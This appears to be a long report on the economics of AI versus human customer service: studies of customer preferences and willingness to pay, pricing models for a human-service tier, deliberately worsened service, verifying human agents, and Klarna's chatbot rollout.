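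Some customer service contacts are embarrassing, such as asking for more time to pay a bill or cancelling a subscription to an adult website. In these cases *i*, the value of human contact as such, is probably negative, so the firm loses nothing by automating the contact as long as the AI agent works.

If luxury customers like to feel superior to the person serving them, they should prefer a person to a machine. In the parcel data, however, people were slightly more likely to choose the robot for expensive goods. The paper reports a 0.97% increase for every 1% increase in value, but its model uses the logarithm of the price, so the real effect is at most about a hundredth of that. These data are weak evidence against the luxury finding, both because the effect is so small and because a courier offers little of the deference that a guest expects from a hotel concierge.

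Past choices predicted whether people would choose the robot much better than anything about the parcel did. Compared with first-time users, people who had last used the robot were about 25 points more likely to choose it, and people who had last used a courier were about 50 points less likely. Some of this is a stable preference and some is probably habit, and the study can't fully separate them. If habit matters, a firm that sends its customers to an AI agent first is also shaping the preferences they later report.

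### Emotional support from a stranger or an AI

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants in three experiments to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, even though a person ought to have the biggest advantage in comforting someone. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and both beliefs strongly predicted their choice.

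In two of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with an AI or a human listener, regardless of their choice. Participants knew which one they were talking to. Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated the conversation as more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a person. Among people who had chosen a person, the AI had no clear advantage on most measures. The AI's replies were no more empathetic to people who had chosen it than to people who had chosen a person, so the difference came from how people received them. People who had chosen a human listener did not measurably benefit from getting one, and they reported less support than they had expected.

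Having a choice may affect how customers rate service in experiments. Taobao's customers, who had no choice, were less happy with the AI agent than with a person. Visitors in Tannenbaum's sales trial, who decided for themselves whether to chat with an AI, were as satisfied as those who chatted with a person. The two studies differed in many other ways, including two years of progress in AI, but part of the Taobao gap may have come from customers who would never have picked the AI. A firm could reduce that gap by letting them go to a person. We can't tell from the experiments whether choosing makes people happier or whether they simply choose what they already like, but the firm benefits about equally either way.

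The conversations also changed people's preferences. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI for a similar conversation in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a separate month-long study of 981 people, daily conversations with ChatGPT shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. So people may say they prefer a person partly because they haven't talked to a good AI.

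In the three experiments, the human alternative was a stranger. The question in the month-long study didn't specify a stranger, and more people initially preferred to discuss personal matters with a human, perhaps because they were thinking of a friend or a therapist. The experiments are the better guide to customer service because a call-centre agent is also a stranger.

### What people say they would hand over

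Surveys about particular tasks give a more cautious picture. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each rated nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 by how much of the task they would want an AI to do. People were most willing to hand over communication and travel tasks, and least willing to hand over tasks involving mental health, physical health and their jobs. They were more willing when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the same task or expected savings. Concern about privacy made no independent difference.

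The low score for mental health contrasts with the experiments of Shi and colleagues, in which most people picked an AI to talk to about their feelings. The score came from a question about how much of a task to automate, while the experiments offered a stranger as the alternative to AI. People may be wary of AI in a sensitive area and still prefer it to the person available. Something similar may be true of money. *Canadians embrace AI for banking questions, but human advice still wins* (Sandle, 2026) reports that Canadians use AI for banking questions but prefer human advice on important decisions. A bank can test that preference only by seeing whether its customers book appointments with human advisers.

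Wheeler and colleagues also asked people how they would like the AI to work, and conclude that many favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a human stays involved or has the final say. But the human in these answers is usually the user. For example, people want to approve a flight before the AI books it, which gives no work to a travel agent. Only 8.8% of the answers included an explicit request to keep review or final authority.

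### Do people want access to a person more than they want to use one?

A customer who doesn't care about human company can still need access to a person. In the earlier example of a disputed $80 charge, the AI agent succeeds six times in ten and a person nine times in ten. On average, a customer recovers $48 by using only the AI agent and $72 by going straight to a person. Trying the AI agent first and moving to a person if it fails succeeds 96 times in 100 and recovers $76.80 on average. Starting with the AI agent is therefore the best plan, and access to a person is worth $28.80 to a customer who does so.

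The plan depends on an easy transfer. The customer in this example needs a transfer four times in ten, and would do better to ask for a person at once if each transfer costs more than $12 in time and irritation. The example also assumes that the cases the AI agent fails on are no harder for a person than other cases. That is generous, because the cases that reach a person are the difficult ones. If the AI agent improves until it succeeds nine times in ten, the value of access falls to $7.20. Access is still worth having, and a survey asking whether it is essential might record the same 87%.

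The interview experiment mostly fits this account. When applicants had a choice, 22% took the human recruiter, but when PSG assigned applicants to the AI, only 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to it. PSG formed the groups at random, so most applicants who would have preferred a person apparently didn't mind the AI enough to refuse it. But applicants wanted a job, and a customer who can switch banks may be less patient.

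The claim fails for some customers, who want to use a person as well as have access to one, but only for practical reasons. In Kagan and colleagues' experiments, people went straight to the live agent even when the chatbot was faster on average, because they disliked the transfer and the uncertainty. The chatbots that their survey respondents remembered failed more often than not, so asking for a person at once was often sensible.

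None of these studies asked customers whether they wanted access to a person and then recorded how many of them used it. A firm could do this cheaply by putting a button for a person on the first screen, keeping the wait the same as for the AI agent, and comparing the share of customers who press the button with the share who call it essential. A bank that grants a transfer only after four requests, like the simulated one described earlier, can't learn this from its own records because only the most persistent customers get transferred.

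## Do customers pay more for a person?

A bank could learn how many customers want free human service by putting a button for it on the first screen. To sell that service, the bank also has to know how much money or time customers would give up for it. Economists have measured this carefully for products. People paid no more for computer games and short stories when they believed a person had made them, but bidders for art prints valued being the only owner more if a person had made the print. The evidence for customer service is very limited, and the closest experiments leave out either a price or a human agent.

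### How to get people to state their true price

When participants won't have to pay, they can name any figure, perhaps to please the researcher or to protest against automation. When they expect to pay the figure they name, they have a reason to name a low one. A method is incentive-compatible if participants do best by stating their true figure.

One common method is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, published in 1964. The participant states the highest price they would pay, and a random draw then sets the price. They buy at that price if it is below their stated maximum, and there is no sale if it is higher.

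Suppose a caller would pay at most $3 to speak to a person. If they say $5 and the drawn price is $4, they pay $4 for something they value at $3. If they say $1 and the drawn price is $2, they miss a purchase that would have left them $1 better off. Saying $3 avoids both mistakes, because the stated figure determines only whether they buy, not what they pay.

Not everyone realizes that they do best by bidding exactly what something is worth to them, so good experiments explain why. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured what people would pay for a week's access to each of four AI assistants after chatting with them. Participants were told that their bid could not change the price, that bidding too low might mean missing out on something they wanted, and that bidding too high might make them overpay. They then answered two practice questions to check that they had understood.

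An auction can also measure what an item is worth to bidders if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If winners paid their own bids, everyone would have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), the plan for a series of auctions of art prints and haiku mugs, puts bidders into groups of four and gives each bidder £12. Before the real auctions, each bidder does a training exercise and gets feedback if they bid anything other than their true value.

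The need to set prices at random may also help explain why there is so little evidence on service. A researcher can easily sell a game at a random price, but a bank would find it harder to tell a worried customer that a lottery sets the price of reaching a person.

### Games and stories

Conlon and Schwardmann used the random-price method in a 1,025-person market for computer games. Each human designer started from a plain black-and-white game, such as a simplified Tetris, and improved it by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For the AI-only games, a language model wrote a single instruction for the same coding agent and could not test the result. Buyers tried the finished game, then stated how much, up to $1, they would pay to play it for at least a minute instead of the plain version.

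In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for the AI's games and 37 cents for amateurs' games. The researchers then recruited 180 professionals from creative industries, including game developers and graphic designers. Buyers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but still paid less for them than for the AI's. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own game would fetch 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals had predicted 17 cents more. Because the AI did the job better, the instrumental part of the human premium was negative.

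The intrinsic part is how much that gap changes when buyers know who designed the game. Across all the studies, knowing this narrowed the AI's lead from 6.8 cents to 6.0, a change of 0.8 cents in favour of people. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the true change could be zero or as high as 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what the average human-designed game fetched in the first study. The experiment rules out a large human premium but not one of 10%.

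Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether their experiment could have missed a real preference for human designers. Buyers who weren't told who had designed a game could not tell, putting the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for people's. Those who saw a label remembered it correctly for 93% of games, so they had not ignored it. Buyers who knew their money would go to the human designer paid no more than buyers who knew it would not. Even people who had just designed games themselves showed no solidarity with other human designers.

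Readers often care who wrote a story, and *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) tested whether they would pay more for one by a person. The researchers gave 654 Americans the first half of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of the readers knew that an AI had written it, and the researchers led the others to believe that Brown had. Readers then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend transcribing text for it. A random draw chose either money or work and then set the amount required.

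Readers who knew that an AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than those who thought it was Brown's, with some of the largest gaps in authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But both groups bid about 18 cents on average, differing by only 0.2 cents, and the work they offered differed by about two seconds. Afterwards, 37% of readers said they would pay more for a human author, mostly because they found human writing more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Among these readers, those who knew about the AI rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but their bids were not clearly different.

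The experiment doesn't quite show that people's bids contradict their ratings, because it was probably too small to detect the expected difference in bids. Among all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a bid 4.8 cents higher, so the lower ratings should have reduced bids by about 1.3 cents. The margin of error was about 2 cents. The result is strong evidence that dislike of AI authorship reduces what people will pay for an 18-cent story by no more than a couple of cents, and weaker evidence that it doesn't reduce it at all.

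The readers were also deciding whether to finish a story they had started, and curiosity about the ending may have outweighed any concern about the author. They decided in private, while some people might pay to be seen supporting human writers.

Taobao's customers gave its AI agent lower ratings, but these results suggest that customers who are less happy with an AI agent may still be unwilling to pay much, or anything, to avoid it.

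### The value of being the only owner

The best evidence for a human premium comes from research on exclusivity. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) propose that people value a thing more when others want it and can't have it. In their model, an object's value to its owner is the owner's own taste for it plus a share of the gap between that taste and the taste of whoever wants it most but is left without it. If the owner's taste for a print is $4 and that other person's is $7, the gap is $3. With a share of one half, the print is worth $5.50 to its owner.

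They tested this with a T-shirt made for the experiment, which participants could buy with $15 they had earned. When everyone could bid, the median bid was $2.50. When the experimenter announced that a few randomly chosen people could not bid, the median bid among the others was $5. In a follow-up, groups bid on a single shirt in an auction. When two people in a group of six could not take part, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than full groups of six did, despite facing less competition.

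Scarcity alone does not explain these bids. In another version of the auction, the experimenter excluded the people who had said they wanted the shirt least. The shirt was just as scarce, but bids were similar to those in an auction open to everyone. Showing off does not explain the bids either, because the effect also appeared in anonymous online experiments with an art print. In one, 100 people stated what they would pay if all of them could buy the print and what they would pay if only a random 60 could. The median was 50% higher when only 60 could buy. If each print cost at least $2 to supply, a seller would have earned more by turning 40 people away.

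In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes new work with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for physical art prints. The researchers varied how much AI had been involved in making the prints and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas attributes this to people seeing anything made with AI as reproducible, however many copies there are said to be.

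The 44% compares one human-made print with another, so it is not itself a human premium. If human-made and AI-made prints both sold for $10 when there were many copies, the only copy would sell for $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if an AI did. The human premium would be $2.30 for the only copy and zero for the mass-produced one. The premium would be larger if people also paid more for the human-made print when there were many copies, and smaller if they preferred the AI's picture.

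The second possibility is realistic. In *The Creativity of AI*, people bid for drawings by commissioned artists and for drawings that the image generator Stable Diffusion had based on the artists' work. The AI's watercolour landscapes drew higher bids than the artists'.

### Why prints and games give different answers

The kind of good can be only part of the explanation. People buy a game to enjoy for a minute, but they hang a print on the wall, and its origin is part of what they own. *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?* (Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments on functional, creative and in-between products. Telling people that a human had made the product had no effect for functional or highly creative products.

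Scarcity probably explains more. Anyone could play a copy of Conlon and Schwardmann's games or read the AI's story, so no buyer got something that others couldn't have. But in Imas and Mandel's experiment, the human maker mattered because there was only one print.

Some human service is exclusive in the same way. A private banker or a hotel concierge who knows a guest by name has little time for anyone else, and other customers may wish they had the same. An agent on a public phone line is available to everyone who waits, so other customers don't envy the caller. A human-service tier shuts out people who don't pay, so its buyers might get some of this value. But in Imas and Madarász's model, that value depends on what the excluded customers want. If AI agents became good enough that customers on the cheaper tier no longer wanted a person, the more expensive tier would lose this part of its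 value as well.

The buyers in these experiments also had no contact with the maker. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between individual producers and buyers might create a preference that a label does not.

Experiments on empathy give some idea of what that contact adds. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. Those who believed a person had written it generally found it more empathetic. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, this belief raised ratings when the reply expressed shared feelings or concern, but hardly mattered when the reply only showed an understanding of the person's feelings.

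Most customer service requires understanding and a solution, so labeling the agent as human will probably matter little for a password reset or a billing question. It should matter more when a customer reports a death in the family or complains that a wedding present never arrived, because they may want someone to feel sorry.

The method of comparison can also change the answer. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports two experiments on art. When 102 people had to choose between two works, they tended to choose the human one, but this preference did not reliably appear when 250 people rated works separately. Abel and Johnson's readers each saw only one version of the story, with one label. A firm's price list shows the human and AI tiers next to each other, so it is closer to the side-by-side design and might bring out a preference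 that Abel and Johnson's method missed. However, a forced choice without prices doesn't measure how strong a preference is, since everyone would choose the human work even if they valued it only one cent more.

### Experiments on service itself

In one of Rubin and colleagues' studies, people chose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. According to the magazine Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human, while the other 60% preferred the chatbot's immediate reply. Some participants even chose to wait just to have a person read what they had written, without getting a reply. This looks like an intrinsic preference, because a reader who never answers can't solve the writer's problem.

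Still, waiting two years for a message is not a great burden, because people can get on with their lives in the meantime, whereas a customer on hold loses every minute. Someone who can wait two years for a reply also has no urgent problem, unlike a traveller with a cancelled flight. Experiments on sympathy have mixed results even when participants give up nothing by choosing a person. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports a preference for people, while most participants in the experiments of Shi and colleagues preferred an AI to a stranger.

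In the waiting experiment by Kagan and colleagues, described in the previous section, participants had to spend real time waiting, and the chatbot label made little or no difference. In the main version, though, waiting longer did not get them a conversation with a person.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment that used real people and real money but did not put a price on the adviser. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT, another participant or nobody, and truthfully told them which. People preferred the AI's advice, and neither adviser changed what they did with the money. The human advisers were untrained participants, so the result is weak evidence about qualified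 financial advisers. But it suggests that people will not pay for advice simply because it comes from a person.

In health care, researchers have mostly used discrete choice experiments, which involve no real money. Participants choose repeatedly between made-up services that differ in several features, including price. If people choose a more accurate service that costs $2 more, the researcher can work out what accuracy is worth to them. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025) asked 957 participants from a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between chatbots that differed in six features, such as accuracy, readability and cost. All the options were chatbots, so the results can't be used to estimate what participants would pay for a nurse. Dong's *A Discrete Choice Experiment to Elicit General Population Preference* applied the same method to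 AI-driven online medical consultations in China, with one scenario for chronic disease and one for acute disease.

Researchers could measure a human premium this way by making "a doctor answers" one of the features. The result would be a stated preference, though, which may not match what people would actually pay. In Abel and Johnson's study, more than a third of readers said they would pay more for a human author, but their bids showed no such premium.

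The closest evidence to a real market comes from the parcel delivery at Chinese universities described in the previous section. For roughly a quarter of customers at one station, a 14-cent cut in the courier's fee was enough to outweigh any preference for the robot. A station that charged 14 cents extra for a courier would presumably lose customers on a similar scale. However, a courier says very little to the customer, so people might well pay more to speak to a person about a disputed bill.

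A bank or an airline could measure the premium for its own service without charging anyone. It could offer customers a credit for starting with the AI agent, set the amount at random to, say, $1, $3 or $10, and count how many refuse. A customer has no reason to turn down $3 unless a person is worth at least that much to them. Some customers would refuse because they expect the AI agent to fail. If the firm repeated the offer as the agent improved, and customers had time to notice, the remaining refusals would show how much they value dealing with a person for its own sake.

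## When does it pay a firm to keep people?

The experiments in the previous section measure how much buyers value a person's involvement. A firm deciding whether to keep its staff also has to know what they cost and how much of that value it can capture in its prices. The share it can capture depends on how much customers differ and on what rival firms offer. Economists worked out the basic theory around 1980 for any product that comes in better and worse versions.

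### One seller with two versions

Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, studied a monopolist that can offer a product at several levels of quality. The seller knows how tastes vary across its customers, but not what any one customer would pay. It therefore offers a menu of qualities and prices, and the customers who care most about quality choose the expensive version.

A bank could sell human service by offering an AI agent on its cheaper account and a person on its more expensive one. In this example, which uses invented figures, human service costs the bank $24 more per customer a year than AI service, which would pay for about seven chats at the costs in Tannenbaum's sales trial. Customers value human service at anywhere from $0 to $60 a year, evenly spread. Those who don't buy it stay on the cheaper account, whatever the bank charges for the person.

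If the bank charges $30 extra, half its customers buy and it makes $6 on each, or $3,000 per 1,000 customers. Its most profitable price is $42, halfway between the $24 cost and the most any customer would pay. At $42, 30% buy and the bank makes $18 on each, or $5,400 per 1,000 customers. Another 30% value human service at more than it costs the bank but less than $42, so they don't buy it.

Some firms do better by including human service in everyone's price. If customers all valued it at between $40 and $60, a firm could charge everyone $40 and earn $16,000 per 1,000 customers. The best separate tier, at $42, would earn only $200 more. A hotel where nearly all guests like having a doorman is in this position, but a bank with many customers who never call is not. *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable?* (Anderson and Dana, 2009) finds more generally that offering two versions tends to pay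 when the upgrade raises surplus (what customers would pay minus the firm's costs) by a larger percentage for customers who would pay more.

### What better AI does to the price

Now suppose that a better AI agent halves what every customer would pay for a person, so values run from $0 to $30. The bank's best price falls to $27, only 10% buy, and profit drops to $300. Values fell by half and profit by 94%, because the person still costs $24. If *M* is the highest value any customer places on a person and *c* is the cost, the bank's profit per 1,000 customers is

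1,000 × (*M* − *c*)² / 4*M*

and the tier disappears once *M* falls to *c*.

Even a profit of $300 may not keep the tier open, because a human team has fixed costs. If a supervisor, scheduling and training cost $60,000 a year, the bank needs about 11,000 customers to cover them before the AI improves and 200,000 afterwards. A small bank would close its tier long before the last customers stopped buying it, unless it could hire a call-centre company that spreads those costs over many clients.

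Cheaper human service would help. If AI assistants also halved its cost to $12, the bank would charge $21, sell to 30% of customers and earn $2,700. But the assistant that Alibaba gave its staff shortened chats by only about 1%.

However, better AI doesn't necessarily lower the price of human work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) models a premium law firm that competes with challengers using AI. Some clients are open to AI, while others have work on which the firm cannot use it. When the challengers improve, they take more of the price-sensitive work from clients who are open to AI. The premium firm's remaining clients care less about price, so it charges more and sells less. This result assumes that the premium firm's own use of AI doesn't change.

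The bank could face the same pattern. Suppose the better AI agent wins over everyone who valued a person at less than $48 and doesn't affect the others. The bank would then charge $48, sell to 20% of customers and earn $4,800.

| Invented example, per 1,000 customers | Single seller's price | Buyers | Profit before fixed costs | Buyers if competition cuts the price to $24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from $0 to $60 | $42 | 300 | $5,400 | 600 |
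| Better AI halves every value | $27 | 100 | $300 | 200 |
| Better AI wins over everyone below $48 | $48 | 200 | $4,800 | 200 |

Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether the customers who most want a person have an instrumental preference, which fades as the AI agent improves, or an intrinsic one. Fewer customers buy human service in either case, so a rising price for it wouldn't show that demand is growing.

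### Why rivals would choose different levels of service

In vertical differentiation, firms compete by offering different levels of quality at different prices. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why firms might choose to do this even if they could all offer the best quality. In the model, firms decide whether to enter a market, then choose quality, then set prices. Customers have the same tastes but different incomes, and richer customers will pay more for quality.

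If two firms choose the same quality, they undercut each other's prices until neither makes a profit. So one of them chooses a lower quality. It gets the customers with less money, the other gets those with more, and both earn a profit. A third firm stays out, because competition among three would push them all to the top quality and their profits to zero.

Applied to customer service, the model predicts that some firms in an industry will sell human service while others sell only AI service at a lower price. An AI-only firm would have a reason not to hire people even if it could afford them, because offering human service too would start a price war with its rival.

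Better AI can reduce both firms' revenue in this model because it makes their products more alike. When the two firms are close in quality, the better firm's revenue is proportional to the quality gap divided by its own quality. If the AI-only firm closes half the gap, the better firm's revenue halves and the AI-only firm's revenue falls by more than half. The better firm can respond by improving its human service, for example by hiring more experienced staff, which would help both firms earn more.

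The model fits service imperfectly. Shaked and Sutton assume that production costs nothing, whereas a person costs much more than software. They find that the market supports exactly two firms only because they assume that the highest income is between two and four times the lowest. A wider range would support more firms. They also assume that everyone agrees which product is better, but some people would rather discuss an embarrassing purchase with a machine. According to *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025), even slight disagreement of this kind can overturn the standard results on pricing several versions of a product. In some cases the seller does best by charging more for the version that customers on average consider worse.

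A human-service tier is also fairly easy to copy. Suppose several banks offer the same two accounts. Each can win customers by charging a little less for human service, until the price falls to the $24 cost. Then 60% of customers buy human service, or 20% after better AI has halved its value to them. Competition therefore doubles the number of people who get human service, and presumably the number of staff, but leaves no money for the supervisor. Some banks would then drop the tier, and the price would recover somewhat.

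A firm can charge more than cost for longer if rivals can't hire people who offer the same thing. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a firm that knows its clients and its sector and competes with suppliers of a generic AI service. If clients consider the firm's service 30% better than the generic one, the firm can charge 30% more. A private banker who has handled a family's affairs for ten years gives a bank this advantage, but a phone line with pleasant staff doesn't, because any other bank can open one.

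### Customers kept and sales made

The bank in the example earns nothing from its staff except the price of the tier. In practice, firms also lose customers when they solve problems badly. Suppose each customer is worth $300 in future profit, and access to a person stops four in every 100 tier customers from leaving each year. That is worth $12 a year per tier customer, so the net cost of providing a person falls from $24 to $12. The most profitable price falls to $36, 40% of customers buy the tier, and profit rises to $9,600.

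This gain lasts only while people are better than the AI agent at keeping customers, and it depends on when they get involved. Wang and colleagues found that Taobao's staff did little to win back customers who were already upset by the time the software transferred them. A bank that sends only its angriest customers to human staff will probably save fewer than four in 100.

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a firm whose customers choose between live agents and a chatbot, or leave if neither is worth their time. The firm decides which to offer, how many agents to employ and how much to spend on training the chatbot. Across the 12 combinations of wages and training costs they compared, the most profitable choice varied between live agents only, a chatbot only, and both.

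In the model, a firm that added a chatbot sometimes kept its agents and had them give better service, for example by making more attempts to solve a problem, instead of cutting staff. Agents could also make a "warm transfer", explaining the problem to a specialist before leaving the call. Customers in the researchers' survey preferred this to an abrupt transfer even when it took longer.

The model's costs are based on an older kind of chatbot. The researchers drew them from interviews in November 2022 with BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs support desks for universities. Its engineers trained each chatbot on lists of questions, and the model assumes that each further improvement costs more than the last. A firm can now buy an AI agent that works from its existing documents and pay for each problem the agent resolves. That makes it less likely that using only live agents is a firm's best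 choice, especially for small firms that couldn't have afforded to build a chatbot.

Human agents can also pay for themselves by selling, but in Tannenbaum's trial they sold about as well as the AI agent and cost $3.34 more per chat. Given the margin of error, they could have turned at most about half a percentage point more visitors into customers. Even then, they would cover their extra cost only if each conversion brought the firm about $600 in profit. A kitchen or a mortgage could bring in that much, but a hotel night hardly could. The Chinese lender described earlier similarly kept its human callers for the larger debts. That profit threshold may rise further, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that many studies find AI persuasive.

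### Making the cheaper version worse

A seller with two versions of a product can charge more for the better one by making the cheaper one worse, and Mussa and Rosen show why this is profitable. Suppose a small cut in the quality of the basic version makes it worth $2 less to customers who care little about quality and $5 less to customers who care a lot. The seller lowers the basic price by $2 and keeps the first group. The second group now finds the basic version $3 less attractive, so the seller can charge them $3 more for the better one. The basic version also costs less to make, which offsets most of the $2 price cut.

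Companies sell deliberately worse versions of their products even when doing so saves them nothing. In 1990, IBM introduced a laser printer at a much lower price than its standard model, but it was the same printer with extra chips to slow it down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). The term "damaged goods" comes from Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996), which points out that everyone may gain from such a product, since the lower price can bring in people who would otherwise have bought nothing.

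A bank could deliberately worsen its cheaper account by hiding the phone number or having its AI agent refuse to transfer customers to a person. In *Pricing Damaged Goods*, McAfee (2007) worked out when this is profitable if the worse version costs just as much to provide. It is never profitable if every customer values the worse version at the same share of the full one, say 80%. It can be profitable if the damage mostly bothers the customers who would pay most. Requiring a Saturday night stay on cheap air fares is close to ideal because it annoys business travellers, who want to be home for the weekend, and hardly affects people on holiday.

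Suppose the bank hides its phone number, and this bothers only customers who already value access to a person at more than $30, making them willing to pay another $10 for it. The bank's best price rises from $42 to $47, 38% of customers buy, and profit rises from $5,400 to about $8,800, provided nobody leaves. If the change bothers everyone equally, the tier still earns $8,800, but the bank has to take $10 off the cheaper account to keep its customers. That costs $10,000 across 1,000 customers, so the change loses money.

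Outsiders find it hard to prove that a firm is deliberately worsening a cheaper service to sell a more expensive one. Consultants told McAfee that FedEx held back second-day packages so that customers would pay for next-day delivery. To check, McAfee sent packages by both services from Pasadena to four addresses. Three of the four second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled overnight, but the fourth arrived early.

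In February 2025, leaked internal documents showed that Hewlett-Packard was keeping support callers in five European countries on hold for at least 15 minutes, according to heise online's *Intentional waiting times on the phone*. HP wanted to nudge customers to solve problems online and to save on warranty costs, according to the staff memo quoted in Pixel Envy's *HP Adds, Then Retracts, Fifteen Minute Minimum Wait Time for Phone Support*, so it was not trying to sell them better support. The technology writer Gruber (2025) quotes a report that HP dropped the policy three days later. A bank that made its free service worse to sell access to a person would risk the same publicity, and the customers it most wanted to sell to would be the angriest.

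Firms also have a reason to keep customers away from people. Dukes and Zhu (2019), in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, model a call centre whose front-line agents can offer only small refunds, so customers who want more must take the trouble to reach a manager. Those with minor or dishonest claims give up, which can increase the firm's profit. An AI agent could easily replace the front-line agents.

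In such a firm, selling direct access to a person means paying more refunds. If the extra refunds came to $8 a year per tier customer, providing the person would cost the bank in the example $32 a year per tier customer. The bank would charge $46, sell to 23% of customers and earn about $3,300 instead of $5,400. No one has shown how common such firms are. Zhu told the Star Tribune that the study relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure what firms do.

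### Proving that the agent is a person

Human service is hard to sell as a premium if customers can't tell whether they are getting it. Jessica Lindsey, who takes American Express card calls for the outsourcing company Concentrix, regularly hears customers demand a real human, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*. Callers are already annoyed by the automated menu when they reach her, and her approved script convinces them that she is a machine too. Futurism reports that she has tried coughing, giggling and asking callers what she could say to prove she is human, but this often makes things worse. People also mistake AI for humans. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who talked to an AI caller named Daniel for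 several minutes before realising what it was.

Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) applies the idea to AI services, whose reliability users often can't fully observe. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that human attention is becoming a credence good too. This matters a great deal to customers who are paying for human company, but little to those with a purely instrumental preference, who can see whether a refund arrived and needn't care who sent it.

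Doubt about whether an agent is human reduces what customers will pay, just as better AI does. If the bank's customers value only human contact as such, and think there is an even chance that the "person" is software, the amount they will pay for human service halves. An honest bank would then again charge $27 and earn $300.

A bank that secretly used software for its human tier would save $24 a year on each buyer, so customers should believe that people staff the tier only if the expected cost of cheating is higher than that. If the chance of exposure is one in 20 each year, exposure has to cost the bank more than $480 per buyer. A large bank that would lose mortgages and savings accounts in a scandal can make the claim credibly. A new company that sells nothing else has less to lose and would need outside proof.

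McGurk and Khachaturov expect buyers to rely at first on people they know or can meet, and later on certificates and trusted brokers. They doubt that software can reliably identify AI from its output, and instead want records of who did the work, made final judgments and bore responsibility, without constant surveillance of the worker. For a call centre, an auditor could compare the hours of calls with the hours on the payroll. This check may not need to be perfect. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulated a market where buyers could not see which AI systems were good, and found that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices if it reliably flags the bad systems.

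Customers might also disagree about what counts as human service. Alibaba's staff could send an AI's suggested reply with one click. McGurk and Khachaturov would ask whether the worker's judgment or attention is part of what the customer is buying. Buyers may apply a stricter test. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions in which Mandel and Imas found that even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. If callers feel the same way, a bank that uses AI assistants to cut the cost of its human tier could remove customers' reason to buy it.

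### When a human-service tier survives

For a single seller, the profit formula determines when keeping people is profitable, if *c* includes all the costs and gains from using a person. The bank adds any extra refunds to the wages, then subtracts the profit from customers kept and sales made. The tier survives if enough customers will pay well above that net cost to cover the fixed cost of a team, which is easier with a larger customer base. Where several firms sell human service, each also needs something the others can't quickly copy, such as long relationships with its customers, or the price will fall towards cost.

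If human representatives solve problems no better than software, keep no more customers and sell no more, a firm can cover their wages only with what customers will pay for human contact itself. The $5 that the customer in the earlier example would pay for it covers about 14 minutes of an American representative's time at the median wage, not counting the building, supervision and time between calls. That might be enough for a short call about a card charge, as long as the customer believed that a person had answered.

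## Which firms have reversed automated service, and why?

Some firms replaced customer-facing staff with software and later brought people back or switched the software off. They may have done so because customers value human service, or to repair the damage from bad software, cope with a rush of calls or settle a union dispute. The best clue to a firm's reason is usually what it restored and what it left automated.

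### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, announced in February 2024 that a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. According to Fortune (2024), the chatbot handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Conversations took two minutes on average instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and Klarna expected its profit to improve by $40 million that year.

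The figure of 700 measured workload, and it is unclear how many people lost their jobs. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, says nobody did, because the agents worked for outside service companies, which moved them to other clients. Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, reported that Klarna had laid off experienced representatives.

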